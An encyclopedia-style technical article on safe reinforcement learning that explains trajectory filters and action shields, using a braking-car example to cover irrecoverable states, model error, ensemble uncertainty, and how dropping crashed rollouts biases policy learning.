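# Safe reinforcement learning by filtering simulated trajectories and shielding actions

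## What trajectory filters and shields do

Trajectory filters and shields are safety mechanisms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. Both rely on a model, meaning anything that predicts the result of an action. A trajectory filter removes or corrects simulated experience that breaks a safety rule before the program learns from it or uses it to choose a plan. A shield blocks or replaces an unsafe action before the program carries it out. Control engineers call shields safety filters, and built them long before they were used with learning programs.

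### Reinforcement learning and its trajectories

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that the agent tries to accumulate. For a self-driving car, the state might be the car's speed and its distance from the next obstacle, the action might be a setting of the accelerator or brake, and the reward might be how far the car travels. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions.

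The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write it as a tuple (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a) is the reward. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. The usual goal is the policy π with the highest expected return:

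J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

This formula does not account for safety. The agent can only discover which actions earn reward by trying some whose results it does not know, so an ordinary learner has to hit a wall to learn that it should avoid one. Even after it stops exploring, the agent can still act unsafely, because the action it rates best may be rated wrongly. The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes this point in arguing against relying on penalties during training.

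The safety rule therefore has to come from outside as a constraint, a condition that trajectories must satisfy, such as never entering a given set of states. Breaking the constraint is called a violation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma ask the engineer to specify only the set of states to avoid. An engineer can usually say that a robot must not fall over, even without knowing which postures make a fall inevitable.

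Running a policy inside a model of the environment produces a simulated trajectory, called a rollout. The model may be a hand-written abstraction, a simulator or a neural network trained on past data. Rollouts require computation but cause no damage in the real world. Many agents learn from rollouts alongside real experience, or use the model to try out plans. Thomas and colleagues point out that such agents can anticipate violations, while an agent without a model typically has to commit a few before it learns to avoid them.

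### Where a constraint can act

A trajectory filter applies the constraint at the earliest opportunity, between simulation and learning. After the agent generates rollouts, the filter tests each one against the constraint and drops or repairs those that fail before the training algorithm updates the policy. This controls what the policy learns from but doesn't constrain what it does afterwards. A neural network that has learned only from safe driving can still choose an unsafe action in a state unlike any in its training data.

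An agent that plans can also apply the constraint to candidate plans. The planner proposes several sequences of actions, runs each through the model, discards any whose predicted trajectory violates the constraint, and picks the most rewarding of the rest. In model-predictive control, a method from control engineering, the agent executes only the first action of that plan and then plans again from the state it actually reaches. Thomas and colleagues object that the computation at every step may be too slow for a robot in real time, and that the planner optimises reward only up to its horizon, the number of future steps it examines.

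A shield checks a single action just before execution. The task policy, which seeks reward, proposes the action, and the shield either allows it or overrides it. Each override is called an intervention. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put the shield. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield placed after the agent checks the chosen action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. In both positions, Alshiekh and colleagues want the shield to forbid only actions that could endanger safety.

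A shield can work without any information about how the task policy chooses actions, so the policy can even be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an F-16 student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the desert. That fixed manoeuvre is an example of a backup policy, which is designed only to maintain safety and takes over when the shield rejects an action.

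### Why checking the next state is not enough

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s in a straight line towards an obstacle. The constraint is that the car must not hit the obstacle. It can accelerate, hold its speed or brake, and full braking slows it by 5 m/s each second. A car with speed v and deceleration b takes v/b seconds and v²/2b metres to stop, so this car needs 2 seconds and 10 metres.

If the obstacle is instead 9 metres away, the car has hit nothing, so its state breaks no constraint, but every course of action ends in a collision. The car is in an irrecoverable state, which Thomas and colleagues define as a state outside the unsafe set from which every possible sequence of actions eventually leads into that set. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the "constraint set", the states that currently satisfy the constraints, from the "safe set", the states from which a controller can keep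 satisfying them forever. For a car at distance d from an obstacle, the largest possible safe set includes speeds up to √(2bd). At 9 metres that limit is about 9.5 m/s, so this car is about 0.5 m/s too fast.

A checker that simulates only 1 second ahead will miss the collision. In that second a fully braking car travels 10 × 1 − ½ × 5 × 1² = 7.5 metres and ends 1.5 metres short of the obstacle. The simulated trajectory contains no collision, so the checker passes it. But the car is still moving at 5 m/s and will hit the obstacle, because it needs another 2.5 metres to stop.

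| Time under full braking | Speed | Distance to obstacle | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m/s | 9 m | 10 m |
| 0.5 s | 7.5 m/s | 4.6 m | 5.6 m |
| 1 s | 5 m/s | 1.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 1.37 s | 3.2 m/s | 0 m (impact) | 1 m |

The car starts 1 metre short of the distance it needs to stop, and it stays 1 metre short as it brakes. The checker has returned a false-safe verdict, a judgment that a trajectory or action is safe when in the real environment it is not. The model's equations of motion were correct, but the checker stopped applying them too soon.

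Checking only the next state is far less safe than checking further ahead. If the agent decides ten times a second, a car at 10 m/s moves 1 metre between decisions. A next-state check will let the car hold its speed until the obstacle is 1 metre away, but the car needed to start braking at least 10 metres away.

Thomas and colleagues show that, for this kind of problem, the simulation needs to look ahead only as far as the time the car takes to stop. A horizon of 1.4 seconds would catch a collision with the obstacle at 9 metres but not at 9.9 metres, where a braking car makes contact after 1.8 seconds. A 2-second horizon covers every case at 10 m/s, but at 30 m/s the horizon has to be 6 seconds. Predictions become less accurate over longer horizons, because a learned model bases each prediction on its own imperfect earlier ones and the errors compound. One way to keep the simulation short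 without missing a later collision is to require that it end in a state known to be safe, such as standstill. The 1-second rollout doesn't meet this requirement, since it ends with the car still moving at 5 m/s.

The same blind spot affects all the points of intervention. With a 1-second horizon, a trajectory filter keeps the rollout, and the policy may learn that 10 m/s at 9 metres is a perfectly good place to be. A planner accepts the plan. A shield lets the car drive into the irrecoverable state and then, when it finally objects, has nothing safe to offer. To be of use it must act one decision earlier, by judging the state to which an action leads. Holding 10 m/s for another tenth of a second uses up a metre, so the shield has to reject "hold speed" as soon as the obstacle is less than 11 metres away. (All these distances assume that the brakes really deliver 5 m/s².)

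*Human-AI Safety* (2024) says the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that actions that break no constraint now can steer a system to where failure is unavoidable. The problem is harder when the environment can move too. If the obstacle is a pedestrian who might step closer, which states are acceptable depends on what the pedestrian could do as well as on the car's options. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore calls a state "dangerous" if the environment could behave in a way that forces a violation whatever the agent does. Under this worst-case definition, the car must slow down even for a pedestrian who will probably stay on the pavement.

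### Penalties and limits on expected cost

Much of the field uses methods that look simpler to make an agent careful. The most obvious is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a violation occurs. Hobbs and colleagues object that the right weight for the penalty is hard for designers to set, that the penalty can damage performance in unintended ways, and that it guarantees nothing once the agent is in operation.

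The weight is not pure guesswork, though. Thomas and colleagues keep violating rollouts in the training data and make them expensive: once a trajectory enters an unsafe state it stays there and earns −C at every later step. For a deterministic environment they prove that the optimal policy takes safe actions wherever it has them, provided that

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards, and H* is the largest number of steps that can pass between entering an irrecoverable state and the violation. For the car at 10 m/s, with ten steps a second, H* is 20. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, C must exceed about 0.22. For a car that can reach 30 m/s, H* is 60 and the threshold is about 0.83. The penalty has to be larger when the violation can come later, because discounting reduces it more.

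The proof applies to the optimal policy, which a learner may never reach. In experiments on four simulated robots, the method achieved similar or better reward than model-free methods, with a fraction of the violations. Some violations still occurred, and a reward penalty cannot block an action that would cause another.

The other common approach is the constrained Markov decision process, which defines a cost c(s, a) alongside the reward. The goal is to find the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total cost J_c(π) stays within a budget d. Algorithms often enforce the budget through a multiplier λ, which Kushwaha and colleagues interpret as the penalty for violating the constraint. The agent maximises r − λc, and the algorithm raises λ when the policy's expected total cost exceeds d and lowers it when that cost is below d.

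A limit on expected cost constrains only the average. If each collision costs 1 and the budget d is 0.01 per trip, a policy that crashes the car once in a hundred trips satisfies the constraint, ignoring discounting. Limiting the average is sensible for energy use or tyre wear, but not for protecting pedestrians. Setting d to zero rules out such a policy in theory, but the multiplier still rises only after the policy has incurred a cost. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish a limit on expected cost from an instantaneous constraint, which must hold at every step. They note that instantaneous constraints are difficult for learning algorithms and that engineers often enforce them with external mechanisms such as safety filters.

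Filters check individual trajectories, and shields check individual actions. Both can enforce safety rules without changing the reward, so a designer can change the car's goal without revising the rules about collisions.

### Origins

The shield descends from the simplex architecture, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They designed it for factories and armed forces that were keeping outdated software because a faulty upgrade could bring down a whole plant. Simplex lets an untested controller run while a trusted safety controller stands ready to take over. They demonstrated it by inviting audiences to insert bugs into a program that was balancing an inverted pendulum. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied it to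 a process in semiconductor manufacturing. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, summed up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and found it in the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller should stay within the stability envelope of a simpler one based on the 747. The word "shield" came from computer science. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, wanted to enforce a few critical properties on hardware too complex to verify, for instance that a traffic-light controller never shows green to both roads. They generated a small component that corrects the output only when it must. Alshiekh and colleagues (circulated in 2017, published in 2018) put such a shield around a reinforcement learning agent and gave the shield an abstract model of the environment so that it could plan ahead.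 In their example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before anything has visibly gone wrong.

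## Choosing a model and finding where it can be trusted

A model's errors carry over to the filters and shields that use it, so a designer has to choose a model and then find out where its predictions hold. If a wet road reduces the example car's braking from 5 m/s² to 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 m/s, and it will crash if the shield starts braking only 10 metres from an obstacle.

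### Models written by engineers

The formula v²/2b is a hand-written abstraction that covers only the car's speed, distance and braking. To write one, an engineer has to know which few quantities determine safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) observes that methods with absolute guarantees rely on strong prior knowledge, such as exact equations of motion or a formal abstraction. Such a guarantee holds for the model, and no calculation inside the model can reveal a factor the engineer forgot, such as wet roads.

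An engineered simulator computes motion in much more detail, from masses, joints, friction and contact forces. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) calls this the common approach in robotics, but notes that making a simulator both fast and accurate takes substantial engineering, and that contact between objects is especially hard to capture. Engineers often guard against simulator errors with domain randomisation, which means training the policy in many versions of the simulator with different frictions and masses. The policy will be unprepared for the real robot if the range is too narrow, and overcautious if it is too wide.

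Simulators also have ordinary bugs. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) examined Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher slides a T-shaped block. The original code attached friction to the wrong kind of software object, so there was no friction between the pusher and the block in any of the training data.

### Models learned from data

A learned model needs recorded transitions (state, action, next state) instead of physics. A popular design, the probabilistic ensemble, uses several neural networks. Each is trained on a different resample of the data and predicts a bell curve over the next state. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe its use on the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that must balance as it drives. After 11 minutes of real driving, a policy trained in the ensemble clearly outperformed a conventional model-predictive controller. However, a neural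 network outputs a prediction for any input, and that prediction may be worthless when the input is far from anything in its data.

A Gaussian process predicts by interpolating between recorded transitions, and gives a variance that grows with distance from them. It needs reasonably smooth dynamics, and exact computation time grows with the cube of the number of data points. Goodall used an approximation that needs less computation to build a shield, starting from a linear backup controller and a region where that controller can hold the system indefinitely. By the end of training, the shield prevented all violations in ten simulated tasks, though some occurred early on, before the variances were well calibrated. In the Hopper task, which uses a one-legged robot with 11 state variables, the shield intervened at every step, and the robot received the full reward for staying upright but none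 for hopping forward. Goodall attributes this to the simple backup controller and its small safe region.

Robots that see through cameras have no ready-made list of state variables. A recurrent latent model such as DreamerV3 compresses each image into a vector, the latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one, the action and a running memory. It can learn from recorded images and actions, with labels marking the failures. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained such a model on images of a toy car that never entered a certain forbidden region, then simulated actions that would take the car there. In the simulation, the car jumped to a safe spot elsewhere, so a filter that relied on it would wrongly classify the actions as safe. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and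 Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, say that Dreamer-type methods struggle in large continuous spaces. Their own latent model does not reconstruct observations and learns only what it needs to predict rewards, costs and later latent states.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a learned model of the car predicts a deceleration of 5 m/s² when the true deceleration is 4.8 m/s². At ten steps a second, the predicted position is wrong by 1 millimetre after the first step, an error small enough to pass almost any test of one-step accuracy. But the error grows with the square of the number of steps in the rollout. It reaches 0.4 metres after 20 steps, about the time the car needs to stop from 10 m/s, and 3.6 metres after 60 steps, about the time it needs to stop from 30 m/s.

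Unstable systems, such as a pole balanced on a cart, are worse. If each step multiplies the existing error by L and adds a new error ε, the error after H steps is

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

With L = 1.1, this is about 57ε after 20 steps and over 3,000ε after 60. If L is below 1, the system damps errors and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L).

Training makes the model's errors more harmful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy searches for actions with high predicted return, so it can find and exploit the places where the model is wrong. For example, the policy will learn to take corners fast if the model overestimates tyre grip at those speeds.

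These errors set an upper limit on the horizon, and irrecoverable states set a lower one. If the designer adds a margin of half a metre to every distance, the slightly wrong car model is usable for about 2.2 seconds. That is long enough at 10 m/s but far too short at 30 m/s, so the designer then has to widen the margin, lower the top speed or find a better model.

Another option is to use the model only where its one-step error is small. Frauenknecht and colleagues discuss a bound on how much a model can overestimate a policy's return. The bound depends on the horizon and on the worst one-step error in the region where the agent uses the model, so shrinking that region to the part where the model is accurate permits longer rollouts. They end a rollout when the uncertainty of a single step passes one threshold, or when the total uncertainty along the rollout passes another.

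### Mapping the trusted region

The most direct check is a multi-step test on held-out data, meaning recorded trajectories that the model did not train on. The tester starts the model in a recorded state, feeds it the recorded actions without correcting its predictions, and compares the predicted state with the real one at every step. The horizon is too long wherever the error exceeds the safety margin. This test would expose the 3.6-metre error that a one-step test misses, but it covers only places that have recordings.

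Elsewhere the designer needs an estimate of the error, and the usual one is ensemble disagreement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the basic formula for M networks f₁, …, f_M with average prediction μ:

u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

The networks start from different random weights, so their predictions tend to differ where data is missing. Where data is plentiful, training pushes them towards the same answer. For example, suppose three networks predict stopping distance and were trained only on speeds up to 10 m/s. At 10 m/s they might predict 9.9, 10 and 10.1 metres, which gives a variance of u = 0.007. At 30 m/s they might predict 70, 90 and 110 metres, which gives u = 267.

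Some spread comes from randomness in the environment, which more data will not remove. To exclude it, Seo and colleagues combine all the networks' bell curves, compute the entropy of the result (a measure of how spread out a distribution is), and subtract the average entropy of the individual curves. If every network predicts the same wide curve, the difference is zero. In a simulated task where a robot arm pulls a block out of a stack, a filter that used this measure left 8% of runs unfinished, compared with 28% for a filter that mixed the two sources of spread. The two filters had about the same failure rate.

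The designer still has to decide how much disagreement is too much. Conformal prediction can set this threshold by counting. For an experiment with a real robot, Seo and colleagues set aside 30 recorded trajectories. They computed the disagreement at every step of each trajectory and scored the trajectory by the level that 90% of its steps stayed below. They took the 28th smallest of the 30 scores as the threshold.

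If a new trajectory comes from the same source as the other 30, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 31. The score therefore has at least a 28/31 chance, just over 90%, of falling at or below the threshold. In general, for N trajectories and a tolerated error rate α, the threshold is the score with rank (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up. Seo and colleagues score whole trajectories because successive steps depend on one another, and the ranking argument fails for dependent data.

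The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data. It doesn't establish how many unfamiliar steps the threshold will catch, since the calibration data contains none, or that predictions below the threshold are right. The choice of threshold still matters. In tests with the toy car, the calibrated filter wrongly labelled about 5% of unsafe states as safe. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased that to 56%. Lowering it by 0.3 cut it to about 3%, but the filter then recognised only 85% of the safe states instead of 93%.

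### Dyna-SAuR: a shield that avoids uncertainty

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, treat uncertainty as a kind of failure. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, needs only a definition of failure and an initial set of recorded transitions. It trains an ensemble of seven networks and defines a "sufficiently certain" set of state-action pairs:

E = { (s, a) : H(Ŝ′) ≤ λ₁ }

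H is the entropy of Ŝ′, the predicted next state once the method has accounted for randomness in the environment. This entropy comes from disagreement among the networks. The threshold λ₁ comes from a rule of thumb based on the training data and has no conformal guarantee.

The shield is a policy that learns only inside the model. It earns +1 for every step on which the state is safe and the state-action pair lies in E. If either condition fails, it receives −100 and the rollout ends. The penalty for an unfamiliar state-action pair is therefore the same as for falling over. Ending the rollout also forfeits future reward, so the shield learns to reject actions that lead to failure dozens of steps later, and nobody has to specify the irrecoverable states.

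In each state the shield draws a flat boundary through the space of possible actions, permits those on one side, and replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. A small penalty discourages it from forbidding more than it needs to. The whole method runs in a loop:

1. Train the ensemble on all the data so far.
2. Train the shield inside the model, until the rollouts it protects stop getting longer.
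3. Train the task policy behind the shield, which includes 40,000 steps in the real environment.
4. Add those steps to the data and start again.

The new data makes the networks agree over a larger area. E grows, and the next shield can permit more.

Eisele and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks, with ten runs of each. In CartPole, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal at position 4.1, near the end of the track at 4.8, without letting the pole tilt more than 24 degrees. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per run and earned more reward than the other safe methods. In Walker, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables and 6 motors had to walk without falling, leaning too far or jumping too high. Dyna-SAuR matched the reward of PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that limits expected cost, on this task. On both tasks, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training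 than any method they compared it with. An ensemble-based learner with no safety mechanism earned the most reward.

The failure count leaves out failures during the initial data collection, which had no safety constraints. A stabilising controller supplied the actions, with added noise and every second action replaced by a random one. CartPole used 30,000 of these steps and Walker used 4 million, the same number as in 100 rounds of the loop. The competing methods got the same number of steps without their failures being counted. Logs from an existing controller could replace this data, but the method would be hard to use on a robot that has no such logs and must not fall. On Walker, performance also stopped improving early, which the paper takes as a sign that the certain set grows too slowly when there are many state variables.

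They also checked the model's accuracy in E on a grid of CartPole states. Every pair inside E had a one-step error below 0.01, and the accurate region extended well beyond E. This is good evidence that the model predicts single steps accurately in E, but the shield learns from long rollouts, and the check did not measure how errors accumulate over them. Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that Dyna-SAuR gives no rigorous guarantee, so it lacks a bound that converts model error into a probability of staying safe.

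### The same idea with cameras

Seo and colleagues built a comparable shield for robots that work from images. They trained a DreamerV3-type model, then a separate ensemble that predicts the model's next latent state. The shield treats a state as a failure if a classifier labels it as one or if the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the conformal threshold. They used rollouts inside the model to train a backup policy and a measure of how close each state is to failure under the best possible actions. If the backup action is too uncertain, the robot can halt and wait for a person.

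They compared the uncertainty-aware filter with an earlier latent safety filter that ignores uncertainty. In the simulated block-pulling task, the task policy alone failed in 41% of runs. The earlier filter reduced this to 30%, and the uncertainty-aware one to 20%. The new filter achieved the lower failure rate by overriding far more actions, 38% compared with 7% for the earlier one.

The real robot was a Franka arm playing Jenga, in which the player pulls a block from a tower without toppling it. The model learned from 720 recorded trajectories, 90 of them failures. For the test, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down. The tower fell again in 82% of replays with the earlier filter, even though they had set it to be more cautious, and in 8% with the uncertainty-aware filter. These replays could not show how well the filter lets a robot finish the game,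 since they tested only whether the tower stayed up.

### When the ensemble agrees and is wrong

On ice, the car in the earlier example brakes at 1 m/s² and needs 50 metres to stop. If the road surface is not among the three networks' inputs, they still predict 9.9, 10 and 10.1 metres. Their disagreement stays at 0.007, so the shield detects nothing unusual.

Khan and Šiljak tested this kind of failure on Push-T. They trained three predictors on top of a fixed image encoder, changed the simulated world mid-run, and compared the results with an otherwise identical run without the change. The table shows the factor by which each quantity rose or fell. Physical error is the distance between the block's predicted and true positions, and the residual is the difference between the predicted latent state and the one encoded from the next camera image.

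| Change | Physical error | Residual | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor becomes slippery | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Friction between pusher and block appears | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Unexpected shove, at the moment it happens | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, prediction error nearly tripled while disagreement among the predictors fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change of lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction. Khan and Šiljak traced the cause to the predictors, which use the block's position but ignore how it responded to earlier pushes. Because all the predictors have this gap, Khan and Šiljak don't expect a more varied ensemble to help.

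That result comes from one simulated task and one type of model, and disagreement did better in other tests. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared rollouts at the same depth in a learned simulator for robots and found that the correlation between disagreement and error never fell below 0.58. As its title suggests, disagreement can rank predictions correctly without giving the size of the error, which is a reason to calibrate any threshold. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 when actions came from the task policy and 0.03, statistically inconclusive, when they were random. The result for random actions matters because a shield needs the estimate most when actions are unusual.

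Disagreement is also less reliable over long rollouts. Khan and Šiljak found that it ranked physical errors fairly well one step ahead (a correlation of 0.56) but hardly better than chance over a whole rollout. They also cite work by Berger and colleagues on recurrent latent models, which include DreamerV3. Rollouts in these models drift back towards familiar latent states, where the ensemble agrees again even though the prediction no longer matches reality. The toy car that jumped to safety is an example. Seo and colleagues partly guard against this by measuring disagreement on each transition, which can catch the jump itself, whereas a filter that checked only the state after the jump would miss it.

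More data doesn't always help either. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term "model inadequacy" for cases where even the best-fitting parameters give wrong predictions because the model's structure cannot represent the truth. With enough data, all the networks in an ensemble can converge on the same wrong prediction. Abbas, Sokota and colleagues found in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (2020) that a network trained to predict the size of its own errors can detect some of these cases, and they suggested using it alongside methods like ensembles. But such a network learns from its errors on the training data, so it would not detect its errors on ice if the car had never driven on any.

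The residual did respond to every change in the table, because it compares the prediction with what actually happened. But it arrives one step late. On ice, braking for a tenth of a second slows the car by 0.1 m/s instead of the predicted 0.5 m/s, which is a clear warning. If the car first brakes 10 metres from the obstacle, that warning comes about 40 metres too late. The warning would help only if the car had tested its brakes earlier, while it still had room to stop.

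## Removing or correcting simulated trajectories before the policy learns from them

A trajectory filter takes a batch of rollouts from the model, labels the safety violations, and drops, truncates or repairs each rollout that contains one. The training algorithm then updates the policy using the filtered batch. Dropping the bad rollouts is simplest, but it can teach a policy to take more risks.

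### Generating and labelling the rollouts

Rollouts usually start from states the agent has visited in the real environment, because the model has data there. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm picks such states at random from its records and runs the current policy for ten steps from each. At every step, a randomly chosen network from the ensemble predicts the next state.

The filter tests every state in a simulated trajectory against the constraint and records the first one that fails. This takes little computation if the constraint is a formula, such as "the distance to the obstacle is above zero". Sometimes the only label is a verdict on the whole trajectory, for example from a person who watched a recording. *TraCeS* (2025) describes an estimator that learns from such verdicts how much each time step contributed to the violation. The method assumes that the verdicts follow a reasonably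 consistent rule.

The first failing state usually comes well after the mistake that caused it. Suppose the car from the earlier example starts 12.5 metres from the obstacle and drives at a constant 10 m/s, and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. The car hits the obstacle during the thirteenth step, but the third action made the crash inevitable, because it left the car 9.5 metres away when it needed 10 metres to stop.

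### Three ways to treat a violating rollout

**Dropping** deletes the whole rollout, so the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty or supply a safe alternative. It works fairly well when the policy learns by imitation, because the policy copies whatever is in its data. *SAFER* (2022) reports that adding unsafe actions to the training data of PARROT, an imitation-based method, led to more violations per step. In *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024), a policy trained only on desirable trajectories earned high rewards at relatively low safety cost. One trained only on undesirable trajectories earned very little reward, because it had no examples of what to do instead.

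Training a policy on safe data doesn't guarantee that it will behave safely. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) describes robot policies fine-tuned on demonstrations that all stayed within set position limits. On average across four manipulation tasks, one policy stayed within those limits on only 51% of steps, and another on 23%.

If a designer does drop violating trajectories, it is better to drop them only from the policy's training data, because the world model needs examples of violations to predict them. *ConBaT* (2023) trained its policy only on safe demonstrations, but its final performance was better when its world model also learned from unsafe ones.

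**Cutting** ends the rollout at the violation and replaces the later rewards with a penalty. The training algorithm's value estimates then carry the penalty back to earlier actions, including the car's third action. The model also doesn't have to predict what happens after a collision, which it would probably do badly.

Cutting a trajectory short without a penalty works only if rewards are positive, so that the agent loses reward by ending early. If a robot instead loses 1 point at every step until it reaches a goal 20 steps away, it can avoid losing 20 points by falling over at once. *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that without positive rewards the agent "tends to kill itself on purpose". *SoloParkour* (2024) guards against this by adding 0.5 to the reward at every step and raising any negative result to zero.

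Cutting trajectories short at every violation can also be too strict. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot in simulation under more than 60 constraint terms, including limits on the torque in each joint. When any violation ended all future reward, the robot learned nothing and earned zero reward. They then multiplied future rewards by 1 − δ, where δ grows with the size of the violation. For constraints that the robot must never break, such as hitting its knees on the ground, δ could reach 1. For softer constraints, the maximum δ rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. With this change, the robot earned a reward of 683 and exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 593 and 8% for a competing constrained method.

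**Repairing** replaces the offending action and simulates again from that point. The filter can find the action by working backwards. In the car's rollout, it would try full braking from the thirteenth step, then from the twelfth, and so on. Braking first succeeds from the third step, where the car is 10.5 metres away and stops half a metre short. Unlike the other two treatments, repair gives the policy an example of the right behaviour. But it needs a backup policy, and repairing this one rollout took eleven extra simulations.

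Shields used during training provide some evidence on the effects of replacing actions. In *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), replacing unsafe actions reduced violations from 4.6% of episodes to none and lowered the reward by about 12%. The learner also has to handle actions it did not choose, and *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) attributes a gradual divergence in the value estimate to frequent replacements.

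The reliability of the labels also matters. Developers of language models face a similar problem when answers exceed a length limit. *DAPO* (2025) points out that penalising these answers can punish sound reasoning just for being long, and tests dropping them instead. It also proposes a graded penalty that grows from 0 to −1 as an answer approaches the limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) agrees that such penalties can add noise, but in its last stage of training, the model trained with the penalty wrote more concisely and outperformed the one trained without it. Filtering for physical safety involves the same choice between penalising and dropping rollouts. Dropping a rollout does less damage if its label is wrong, but dropping a correctly labelled crash discards the evidence against the action that caused it.

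### How dropping can make a policy less safe

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 6. The risky action gives a reward of 10 half the time and otherwise crashes, which gives 0, so its mean reward is 5. If the filter drops every crash, the remaining data contain only rewards of 10 for the risky action. Any method that averages the surviving returns of each action will estimate the risky action's value as 10 and prefer it to the safe one.

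This is survivorship bias. Repair can also cause it if the filter replaces the risky action only in rollouts that crashed, because the risky action then still appears only in rollouts that scored 10.

What happens in a policy-gradient algorithm depends on a detail that designers often treat as harmless. These algorithms adjust the policy's parameters θ in the direction that raises the expected return R. For a single choice of action a, that direction is

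∇E[R] = E[ R ∇log π(a) ]

The algorithm estimates the right-hand side from samples. Let K be 1 if the filter keeps a sample and 0 if it drops it. Once the agent has chosen an action, chance alone decides whether it crashes, so θ affects K only through the choice of action. The gradient on kept samples is therefore

E[ K R ∇log π(a) ] = ∇E[ K R ]

The algorithm maximises E[KR], which counts every crash as a return of zero. In the example that happens to be correct. The risky action scores 5, the safe one scores 6, and the policy learns to choose the safe one. (Dividing by the number of kept samples instead of the batch size changes the length of the gradient but not its direction.)

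Subtracting 7 from every reward shouldn't change which action the policy learns, since the true means become −2 for the risky action and −1 for the safe one. But the filter still counts a crash as 0 instead of −7. The risky action scores ½ × 3 = 1.5 and the safe action scores −1, so the policy learns to take the risky action. In this example, subtracting any number greater than 2 has the same effect.

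Policy-gradient algorithms make this kind of subtraction routinely. They subtract a baseline b from every return to reduce noise in the gradient. Without a filter, the baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, because E[∇log π(a)] = 0. With a filter, the corresponding term is E[K ∇log π(a)], which equals the gradient of the survival probability and is generally not zero. For a fixed b,

E[ K (R − b) ∇log π(a) ] = ∇E[ K R + (1 − K) b ]

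Dropping a crash is therefore equivalent to paying the agent b for it.

A common choice for b is the mean return of the batch. If the algorithm computes it over kept samples only, then b = E[KR]/P(K = 1), and the quotient rule gives

E[ K (R − b) ∇log π(a) ] = P(K = 1) · ∇E[ R | K = 1 ]

The algorithm now maximises return conditional on survival, regardless of how often the agent survives. If the policy chooses the risky action with probability p, the true mean return is 6 − p, while the mean over surviving trajectories is (6 − p)/(1 − p/2).

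| Probability of the risky action | Crash rate | True mean return | Mean return of kept rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 5.5 | 7.33 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 10 |

The mean return of the surviving trajectories keeps rising until p = 1, so an engineer who watches only the filtered returns will see steady improvement while the policy moves towards crashing half the time.

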